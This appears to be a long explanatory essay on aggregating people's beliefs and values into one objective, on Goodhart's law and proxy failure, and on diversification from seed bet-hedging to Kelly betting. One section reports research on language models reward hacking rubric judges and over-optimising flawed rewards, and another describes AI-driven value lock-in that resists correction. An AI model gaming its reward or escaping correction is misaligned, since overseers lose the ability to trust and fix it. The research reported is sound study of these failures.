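The machine that makes this bet has no fixed utility function over outcomes. It ranks "Alice gets it all" above "Bob gets it all" when the cake is red and reverses the ranking when the cake is green, though neither person cares about the colour. We could describe its choices with a utility function over whole histories that include the colour, but we could describe the slow clock's behaviour that way too.

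Critch also describes the machine as behaving as if it were unsure whether it is in a world where Alice's beliefs are accurate and her utility function is the right one to pursue, or in a world where both are true of Bob. Evidence about the cake then counts as evidence about whose interests matter. Critch calls this a fiction, but suggests that someone who combined several outlooks in this way might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question.

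Whoever better predicts what the machine observes therefore gains influence over every later decision. Someone who forecasts the weather well, for example, gains a larger say over schools. Luck can also shift influence. If the coin is fair, Alice and Bob are equally wrong about it. But after a hundred tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about eight on average, and a difference of eight makes the ratio of Alice's and Bob's weights about 43 million to 1.

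Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tried the rule on a simulated grid. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a fifth of its moves would slip. In a world where moves always worked, the agent set off for goal 2 and turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves, a run that the second person would have given a 17% chance. In a slippery world, the first move slipped. The first person had been overconfident in ruling out slips, so that person's weight fell to zero. No later evidence could raise it, so the person permanently lost all influence over the agent.

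The experiment also tracked what the losing person expected to receive. In the world without slips, the second person's expectation stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Although both people accept the bet beforehand, Desai and colleagues note that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The rule also relies on people to report their beliefs honestly. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published the experiment, thought the rule removed the temptation to cheat, because accurate predictions increase a person's weight. Critch thought people might still have reasons to misreport, as in the cake example. Suppose Bob is honest but Alice claims to think red and green equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight is only 1.8 times hers, so the machine splits the cake.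 By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18 instead of 27, which is less than he would get from always splitting the cake.

A Pareto optimal policy is also not necessarily fair. Critch points out that a machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, so the starting weights have to be chosen on some other basis. Another reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

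### Agreement for opposite reasons

A more basic objection to the bet is that Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 of a unit when there is only one unit to divide. If the chance of heads is p, their expected shares are p and 1 − p, which sum to 1 whatever p is, so the bet looks better than an even split to both of them only because at least one is wrong about p.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions that could have a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to destroy it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin denies that this gives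 an outside organisation a reason to build it, because the organisation is supposed to act on the people's own reasons, and those conflict. It may still decide to build the bridge, but it would then have to take a side.

Voting rules can win support in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each side believes it has more than two thirds of the votes.

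*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2 and prefer not to fight.

Mongin also applies the argument to cases where everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect, the other wants only the second, and both think the bridge is worth having overall. Mongin still finds their agreement spurious. This case is less convincing, because both groups will get what they expect and be glad of it, whereas someone must be disappointed when people agree only because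 they expect different outcomes.

Unanimity also conflicts with a single utility function. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts results by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979 and by Mongin in the 1990s. Suppose society, like each of its members, must have one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the members' beliefs differ, following every unanimous preference leads to some form of dictatorship. In Mongin's version, society adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Critch's machine avoids this because it does not keep its beliefs separate from its values.

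The difficulty remains even if people are unsure enough to hold a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and leave some options unranked. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a society that respects unanimity can then take everybody's tastes into account only if all their sets have at least one distribution in common.

### Combining beliefs and tastes separately

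Gilboa and colleagues keep one set of probabilities and one utility function for society, but they don't require society to follow every unanimous judgment. Their restricted Pareto principle applies only when people agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too.

They prove that this principle holds if and only if society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The weighted sum follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The principle also restricts beliefs. For example, if everyone considers an event 50% likely, everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event 50%. As with Harsanyi's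 theorem, ensuring that all the weights are positive requires further conditions.

A society that gives the two gentlemen equal weight assigns each an even chance of winning and prefers that they not duel. In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, and splitting the cake produces 40. A society that weighs Alice and Bob equally therefore splits the cake, whatever probability it gives to red, whereas Critch's machine takes the bet when it starts with the same weights.

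The two approaches also respond differently to evidence. Suppose society starts with the average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the coin and then sees a head. It now weights Alice's beliefs over Bob's by 9 to 1, so it gives the next toss an 82% chance of heads (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This gives Alice's predictions more influence without giving her interests any more weight.

This works only if society averages once and then updates. Alice and Bob are each certain about the coin, so a head changes neither opinion, and averaging their opinions again would still give 50%. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes this general conflict between averaging and updating. It reports that Franz Dietrich avoids the conflict with a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. In the coin example, though, the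 geometric average stays at 50% however many heads appear, so society never learns who was right.

Averaging can also discard what people know. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and tell nobody its colour. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, knowing that 10% of the balls in the urn are white. Someone who drew white says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. Yet the restricted principle requires society to assign a probability of 10%, because both people do.

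Other versions of the principle change which agreements count. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that beliefs can be wrong but tastes can't, and they count a unanimous preference if a single belief could justify it for everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to insure a house they share, though she puts the yearly risk of fire at 1% and he puts it at 3%. Under the 2004 principle, their agreement doesn't count because their probabilities differ. Under the 2013 test, it counts if both would still want the insurance at, say, 2%. The coin bet fails this test because Alice prefers it to an even split only if heads is more likely than tails, and Bob only if tails is more likely than heads.

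### What a designer has to decide

Whichever approach a designer prefers, people should share their evidence first. That would solve the urn problem, because each person would learn what the other had drawn. Critch's theorem similarly requires that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still not want to change their own. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree in this way, so any remaining disagreement must come from different starting probabilities.

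The designer then has to choose between honouring every agreement and having one utility function. Moving weights suit a few parties who understand the bet and could otherwise walk away. Critch has in mind two nations that might race to build rival AI systems if a shared one were less attractive to them. Refusing to let them bet through the shared system could make agreement harder. A guaranteed minimum weight for each party would limit the loser's losses, but it might also rule out a bet that both parties want to make.

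The choice is easier for a universal utility function, because weights that shift toward people whose predictions prove more accurate don't produce a single function. They could also take influence from people who never agreed to bet, including children and anyone whose poor schooling left them with worse predictions. A designer who wants one function must therefore overrule some unanimous preferences, and should state which ones.

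A designer must still decide whose beliefs the function's user should act on. Pivato and Tchouante argue that this is a question about knowledge, that the weights on people's utilities are a question of ethics, and that one theorem shouldn't settle both. They derive the weighted sum of utilities from choices about events whose probabilities even people with very different beliefs nearly agree on, such as whether a far decimal place of tomorrow's temperature will be a 7. This leaves society's beliefs open, so a designer could give a good forecaster's beliefs extra weight without also giving extra weight to her utility.

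## Testing what an error in the objective costs

Suppose a designer has made all these choices and written down a function that is nearly right. A weak agent that pursues it will probably do much of what the designer wanted. A powerful agent will search far more outcomes for the highest score, and the one it finds may score well only because of the error in the function.

### How proxies fail

A proxy is an objective that stands in for the one we mean. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control, and people now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any case in which pursuing a proxy harms the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

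In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors. If the goal and the error have the same bell-shaped spread, an option that scores 4 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points above the mean on the goal. Even so, a higher score still indicates a better option.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this reassurance holds only if large errors are rare enough. Suppose 100,000 people take an ability test. Most scores are within a few points of the truth, but a marking error adds 20 points to one score in a thousand. An employer who hires the top 10,000 gets mostly able people, but one who hires only the top 100 gets the people whose scores were raised by the error, and their ability is only average.

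Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches conditions in which the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were. A medicine may help more at each higher dose in a trial but kill at ten times the highest dose tested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows more powerful. A universal function is particularly vulnerable because it has to rank outcomes unlike any that people have experienced.

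Causal failure happens when an agent changes the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In adversarial failure, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

### When the function leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that pursues the proxy to its limit must eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

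The first condition is that continuing to change the world in any direction eventually becomes impossible or makes the world worse than whatever level we named. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the first condition fails, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit without this guaranteed loss.

The argument for the theorem starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states worth at least some level u to the person. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy mentions. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore ends up below u.

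Suppose there are 100 units to divide between two goods, a and b, and the proxy counts only a. The table compares two possibilities for what the person really values.

| Units of a and b | Proxy | True value if ln a + ln b | True value if √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 14.1 |
| 90 and 10 | 90 | 6.80 | 12.6 |
| 99 and 1 | 99 | 4.60 | 10.9 |
| 99.99 and 0.01 | 99.99 | about 0 | 10.1 |
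| 100 and 0 | 100 | falls without limit | 10 |

Both conditions hold if we measure each good by its logarithm, which falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. Raising a from 99 units to 99.99 then increases the proxy by 1% but reduces the total from 4.60 to zero. With square roots the second condition fails, because the value of b can't fall below zero, and the total is still 10 when b runs out. The harm therefore depends on what life is like without b. The logarithm suits a necessity such as oxygen, while the square root suits something like live music, which people would miss but could do without.

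A wrong weight can be much less harmful than an omission. If the designer writes ln a + 0.5 ln b, giving b half its true weight, the agent chooses about 67 units of a and 33 of b. The true value, ln a + ln b, is then 7.71, a loss of only 0.12. But the loss stays this small only if the proxy has diminishing returns. An agent that maximises the linear proxy a + 0.9b will choose 100 units of a and none of b, even though the weights are nearly equal.

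### Over-optimised language models

If the world starts with 10 units of a and 90 of b, pursuing a improves the outcome until the split is even and then makes it worse. Language models show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the pattern for learned reward models, and recent experiments found it in training with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer.

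Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A second model, the judge, decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had newly credited. On medical questions, the share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

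The better judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% concerned accuracy or things to avoid. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

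This is close to the situation in the theorem, with conciseness and accuracy as the neglected attributes. But the panel members are also language models and may share blind spots with the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and don't claim to have shown that the missing penalties caused the decline.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline by having a cheap training judge and a more expensive one grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the expensive judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make the two scores diverge, but a bias that changed with the model's answers could.

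Yang and colleagues then removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. For the largest model, removing about half raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The scientific score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

Models don't always exploit the difference between a proxy and the goal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. Others learned to do so after researchers first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 examples, only 1.2% of which showed the exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two.

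It also matters which answers a proxy gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies with errors in different places. When a proxy misranked the best answers, results looked acceptable under light optimisation and collapsed under heavier optimisation. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly did almost as well as a perfect one under moderate optimisation. A strong optimiser selects from the highest-scoring options, so a designer should check those most carefully, but for a universal function they are also the outcomes that people know least about.

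### If value is fragile, so is agreement

Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile, in that removing one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a future worth almost nothing, in which a mind replays a single perfect experience for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, connects this view to extremal failure. Two functions may agree about familiar situations, but an agent that optimises one over every possible arrangement of matter may choose an arrangement that scores no higher on the other than a random one.

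Carlsmith points out that this argument also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a blissful simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard their values would also destroy nearly everything of worth. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree about much in ordinary life. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. If small differences in values do that much damage, two people's values after careful reflection may be as bad by each other's standards as a machine's would be.

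Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks many people would do much better with the future than a machine that maximizes paperclips, and he suggests that if human differences turn out to be tolerable, some differences between people and AI systems may be too. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are of a rather specific kind. Each removes something entirely, like the proxy that ignores b. People who merely weigh the same goods differently, with diminishing returns to each, can accept one another's best outcomes, as the loss of 0.12 suggests. A person or function that gives no weight to something others can't do without is more dangerous.

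### Mistakes that nobody can correct

People have survived many bad objectives because the objectives didn't last. Rulers died, officials ignored their orders, and children disagreed with their parents. Advanced AI could remove these accidental protections and cause lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

An institution staffed by AI systems wouldn't depend on people whose loyalties might change. It could store copies of a detailed statement of its values, or of a whole artificial mind to interpret them, in many places, and use error correction to keep the copies exact. In a new situation, it could restart a copy of the original mind and ask it what to do. If the institution also had far more economic and military power than anyone else, it could prevent rivals from forming, and might last for millions of years.

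This argument is about what may become possible, not what is likely. It depends on the assumptions that designers will learn to give AI systems exactly the values they intend, and that the world's main powers will create or tolerate a dominant institution. Permanence could also be useful, for example to protect democracy or enforce a ban on a terrible weapon.

But the same techniques preserve mistaken values just as reliably as good ones. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of drifting from their original values, the chance that a majority drifts is less than 1%. A majority vote therefore removes most random drift, but it doesn't correct an error that all five started with.

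Lock-in also multiplies the harm from an error. Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of finding and correcting an error, so it lasts 50 years on average. If lock-in reduces that chance to one in a million, the error lasts a million years on average. If it does the same harm each year, the total harm is 20,000 times greater.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to write a more complete function. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the information this would take for a highly capable agent with a fixed objective that concerns only outcomes. The bound is roughly proportional to the number of safe outcomes a designer must list before reaching one the agent can bring about, multiplied by the information needed to identify each. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs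 about a million entries.

The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Real values are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. An extension of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but still treats each group as independent of the rest. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against listing good outcomes one by one, but a weaker one against using a function that captures a general pattern.

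Another remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises. A quantilizer takes a range of ordinary actions, such as the plans a competent person might propose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. It is then at most 100 times as likely as the person to choose any given action, so a disaster the person would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in 10,000. But the quantilizer will never choose a plan that nobody would have proposed, which may rule out the discoveries people wanted from a powerful agent. The risk also accumulates, so 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

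Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a designer who can convey very little information can find a proxy and a limited degree of optimisation that do better than an uninformed agent. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to make results worse. Developers can look for that point during training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely a model's ordinary answers resembled the answers it gave when shown the rubric, and this resemblance peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers can then go back to an earlier version of the model, as long as they haven't yet let the model act on the world.

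A designer could also forbid the robot to change anything the proxy doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot would need to recognise attributes that nobody has listed. The rule also blocks worthwhile trade-offs. In the example with 100 units, a can grow only if b shrinks, so the robot could never move from 10 units of a to 50.

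Keeping the agent uncertain about its objective can protect something the designer forgot to include. Suppose the agent is sure that a matters and thinks there is a 1% chance that b matters equally. It maximises ln a + 0.01 ln b and leaves about one unit of b. If b does matter, the result is worth 4.59, whereas an agent certain that b didn't matter would have driven the value down without limit. Eckersley conjectured that uncertainty would also make powerful agents less inclined to disempower others.

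This protection wastes the resources the agent set aside if b turns out to be worthless. It also requires a common scale for the rival functions, and the choice of scale is as arbitrary as it is when comparing different people's utilities. Above all, it covers only possibilities that the agent considers. If the designer never thought of b, the agent assigns zero probability to b having value and uses b up.

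The remaining remedy is to let people revise the function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a person who checks the robot at regular intervals and tells it to pursue the attributes that would then add the most value per unit of resources. Starting from 10 units of a and 90 of b, she would have it pursue a and stop it near 50 of each. They prove that each round leaves her better off if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't obstruct her, and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If it shifts 5 units from b to a between checks, she can stop it in time. If it shifts 89, she finds 99 units of a and one of b, and the value has fallen from 6.80 to 4.60.

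Revision therefore reduces speed as well as requiring attention. It can also bring diminishing returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. People have to notice that something is wrong, too, which may be easier if some agents have other objectives and reasons to complain. A designer who keeps a function open to correction also has to accept that whoever can revise it could corrupt it or make it worse.

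## Spreading strategies while keeping one objective

People can't correct a utility function once everyone who pursues it has died out. The usual protection is variety. If agents do different things, a disaster that ruins some may spare the rest. Biologists have worked out this insurance argument in most detail for seeds.

### Seeds that stay in the ground

An annual plant lives for one season. A seed that sprouts can produce many new seeds if the rains come, but almost none if they fail. If it stays dormant, it produces nothing that year but will probably survive to the next. The biologist Dan Cohen modelled this tradeoff in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) and derived the fraction of seeds that should sprout for any odds of good and bad years.

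Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Sprouting seeds multiply by 4 in a good year and by 0.1 in a bad one, while dormant seeds lose a tenth of their number every year.

| Share that sprouts each year | Good year | Bad year | Average | Typical yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0.1 | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half | 2.45 | 0.5 | 1.475 | 1.11 |

A good year and a bad year together multiply the all-sprouting population by 0.4, so its typical yearly growth factor is the geometric mean, √0.4, or about 0.63. Because this is below 1, the population dies out. A fully dormant population also dies out, though more slowly. But if half the seeds sprout each year, the population grows by a factor of √(2.45 × 0.5), or about 11% a year. Starting from a million seeds, ten good years and ten bad ones leave about 105 seeds if all of them sprout, 122,000 if none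 do, and 7.6 million if half do. With these numbers, the best share of seeds to sprout each year is 42%, which does only slightly better than half.

Biologists call this bet-hedging. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, which cites a 1987 paper by Seger and Brockmann, defines it as lowering average fitness to reduce its yearly variation, and so doing better in the long term. Sprouting half the seeds lowers the average from 2.05 to 1.475 but produces long-term growth instead of decline.

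The average is a poor guide here because a few very lucky cases account for most of it. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches one. If all the seeds sprout, the expected population after 20 years is 1.7 million times the original. About 61% of that expectation comes from the one-in-a-million case in which all 20 years are good.

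The mixture works because the two kinds of seed replenish each other. Half of all the seeds sprout each year, so a good harvest refills the dormant stock. If half the seeds instead came from a line that always sprouts and half from a line that never does, neither line could replenish the other, and a million seeds would shrink to about 61,000 over the same 20 years.

A plant can also hedge by making every seed equally cautious. *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* calls this conservative bet-hedging and contrasts it with diversified bet-hedging, in which the seeds differ and are therefore less likely to fail together. In a version called adaptive coin-flipping, chance determines what each seed does, so a single inherited rule produces the variety. Researchers have clearly demonstrated delayed germination of this general kind in Sonoran Desert plants that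 live for one year, according to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*.

A population with a higher geometric mean growth rate is not always more likely to survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of 100 individuals whose growth varied at random. In one set of simulations, every population had a geometric mean of 0.95, so all of them would eventually die out. After 100 generations, more of the populations with widely varying growth were still alive than of those with steadier growth, presumably because a shrinking population needs some unusually good generations to last. Okabe and colleagues also simulated animals that divide their offspring between a rich but risky habitat and a poor but steady one. Survival was most likely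 with some offspring in each, but the best division depended on the number of generations considered.

### The same gamble with money

In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs found the corresponding rule for gamblers. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states it as choosing the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of the factor by which wealth grows. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so this also maximises the geometric mean. If one gambler follows Kelly's rule and another uses a fixed set of bets that is not Kelly optimal, the ratio of the first gambler's wealth to the second's tends to infinity over time with probability one.

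For a single bet, the gambler should stake a fraction of her wealth equal to the edge divided by the odds. A 57% chance of winning at even money returns 1.14 on average for each unit staked, so the edge is 14% and she should stake 14% of her wealth. A 19% chance at odds of five to one has the same edge, but she should stake only 2.8%, because she will usually lose.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is right only for people with one particular utility function. In a 1971 paper, reprinted as *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), he accepted that the rule makes it "virtually certain" that a bettor will end up richer over a long enough sequence of bets. He denied that this makes it the best rule for maximising expected utility over any finite number of bets. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) summarises his point as being that no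 single strategy can maximise every possible utility function.

The seed example shows how much the choice of utility function matters. Suppose the owner wants to maximise the expected utility of x, the number of seeds she ends up with. For each function in the table, the best share of seeds to sprout doesn't depend on how many years she plans for.

| Utility | Best share to sprout | Typical yearly growth |
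|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | 0.63 |
| √x | 83% | 0.90 |
| ln x | 42% | 1.11 |
| −1/x | 19% | 1.05 |

An owner with a square-root utility function sprouts 83% of her seeds, and her stock typically shrinks by 10% a year. After a century, she has a 99.9% chance of having fewer seeds than a neighbour who sprouts 42%. But by that function, her strategy has more than 150 times the expected utility of her neighbour's, because her seeds multiply so much in the rare centuries with many good years.

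*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that people like her will almost surely end up with less utility by their own standard, since most of their expected utility comes from events whose probability vanishes over time. That is true, but it doesn't refute Samuelson. If the square root describes her preferences between gambles, she has already accepted probable ruin in exchange for a small chance of an enormous harvest, and if she finds that exchange absurd, she has a different utility function.

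In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), the physicist Ole Peters argues that the logarithm in such problems appears only because the gains multiply, and is not a utility. This explains why the same formula suits both seeds and money, but an agent still needs a reason to care about long-run growth.

The long-run advantage of Kelly betting can also take a long time to appear. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly betting but agrees that it maximises only logarithmic utility. He reports 1,000 simulated sequences of 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. Kelly bettors who started with 1,000 ended with a median of 17,269, but 13% failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest had 18 left. Staking half as much reduced the median to 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*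 finds that Kelly's rule can take very many rounds to pull ahead when the risks are high, as in many business ventures.

Samuelson's objection also applies to a universal utility function. An agent that values each extra seed equally will sprout them all, and an agent that adds up welfare across people will treat gambles over the number of happy people the same way. Such an agent will risk everything on the option with the highest average outcome. A designer who wants it to hedge must give its utility function diminishing returns or put a high value on survival itself.

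### The limit of diversification

Hedging helped the seeds because drought doesn't harm the dormant ones. When the same events affect every strategy, adding more strategies does much less. To measure how much less, suppose there are n risks, each with variance σ², where variance is the square of the standard deviation. The correlation r between any two of them is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion. The variance of their sum is n lots of σ², plus rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

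σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term disappears and the first stays the same. The table gives the percentage of the original variance that remains.

| Number of risks | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 60% |

When risks have a correlation of 0.6, adding more of them never removes more than 40% of the variance, so two independent risks are safer than a million correlated ones. Someone with ten such risks would reduce the variance far more by halving the correlation, which cuts the remaining variance from 64% to 37%, than by adding another thousand risks. It is therefore worth looking for strategies that fail for different reasons, whether in crops, investments or AI systems.

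### Insurance in nature

Ecologists have tested the argument on whole communities of species. Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, state the "insurance hypothesis", which holds that an ecosystem with many species is more likely to have some that keep it working if others fail. Variety makes output steadier and may also raise its average, because different species can do well at different times.

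*Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* reports an experiment with marine bacteria. When conditions fluctuated, more diverse communities had higher average abundance and production, and their production varied less. The experiment did not test whether this happened because the species suited different conditions, which is the mechanism the hypothesis proposes.

The best-known figures come from Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), who used five decades of data on sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, where several hundred separate populations have adapted to their own streams and lakes. They calculated that the number of salmon returning each year would vary 2.2 times as much if all the fish belonged to one uniform population. The fishery would also close ten times as often, which according to SeafoodSource's *Population diversity vital to salmon fisheries*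 means once every two or three years instead of once every 25.

We can also use these numbers to estimate how much the populations vary together. If variability means standard deviation and the populations are equal in size, a reduction by a factor of 2.2 leaves about 21% of the variance. With several hundred populations, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.2. Several hundred real populations would therefore steady the catch about as well as five independent ones. This is a rough calculation, since real populations differ in size and in how closely they are related. The comparison by Schindler and colleagues is also a calculation, because nobody has observed Bristol Bay with a single population.

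Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied variation within nine of these populations. Salmon vary in how long they live in fresh water and in the ocean, and populations with more of this variety had less variable growth. Their growth also tended to be lower over one or two generations, and higher only over longer periods.

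### What variety costs

Hedging is wasteful when the future is known. If every year were good, a population that sprouted only half its seeds would multiply by 2.45 a year instead of 4, and after ten years it would be about 1/135 the size of one that sprouted them all. Even when the years vary, a good forecast helps more than hedging. Plants that could tell in advance which years were good would sprout only in those years and multiply by an average of √(4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.9 a year. That is 90% growth, compared with 11% for plants that sprout half their seeds every year. Where the changes are regular, as with the seasons, plants can respond to conditions as they arise and don't need to hedge.

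One hedge can also reduce the need for another. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* models both whether a plant's seeds sprout in a given season and when they do. If more seeds stay dormant, a larger share of the others should risk sprouting early, because the dormant seeds already protect the plant against a bad year.

Some disasters wipe out a population whatever its strategy, and hedging may then make things worse. Suppose fires in the bad years kill nine-tenths of the seeds, dormant or not. The population is then typically multiplied each year by 0.63 if all the seeds sprout, 0.49 if half do, and 0.3 if none do. All three populations die out, but the one whose seeds all sprout lasts longest, because dormant seeds miss the growth of the good years and are no longer safer in the bad ones.

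Variety can also spread effort too thin. If a vaccine project needs 40 scientists to make progress, a laboratory with 100 can run two projects, but if it starts five it will probably finish none. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, describes the general problem as a choice between exploration (trying new possibilities) and exploitation (improving and using what already works), which compete for the same resources. An organisation that only explores has many undeveloped ideas and isn't particularly good at anything. If it only exploits, it can get stuck with a method that is worse than others it never tried.

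March thinks organisations tend to err towards exploitation because its rewards are quicker and more certain. To study this, he simulated 50 people and a "code", an official set of beliefs on 30 facts. In each round, people adopted some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifted towards the beliefs of people who were more accurate than it was. People who adopted the code's beliefs quickly soon shared its mistakes too, so they could no longer help correct it. The code ended up most accurate when it changed quickly and people adopted its beliefs slowly. For any given average learning speed, a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than people who all learned at the same rate.

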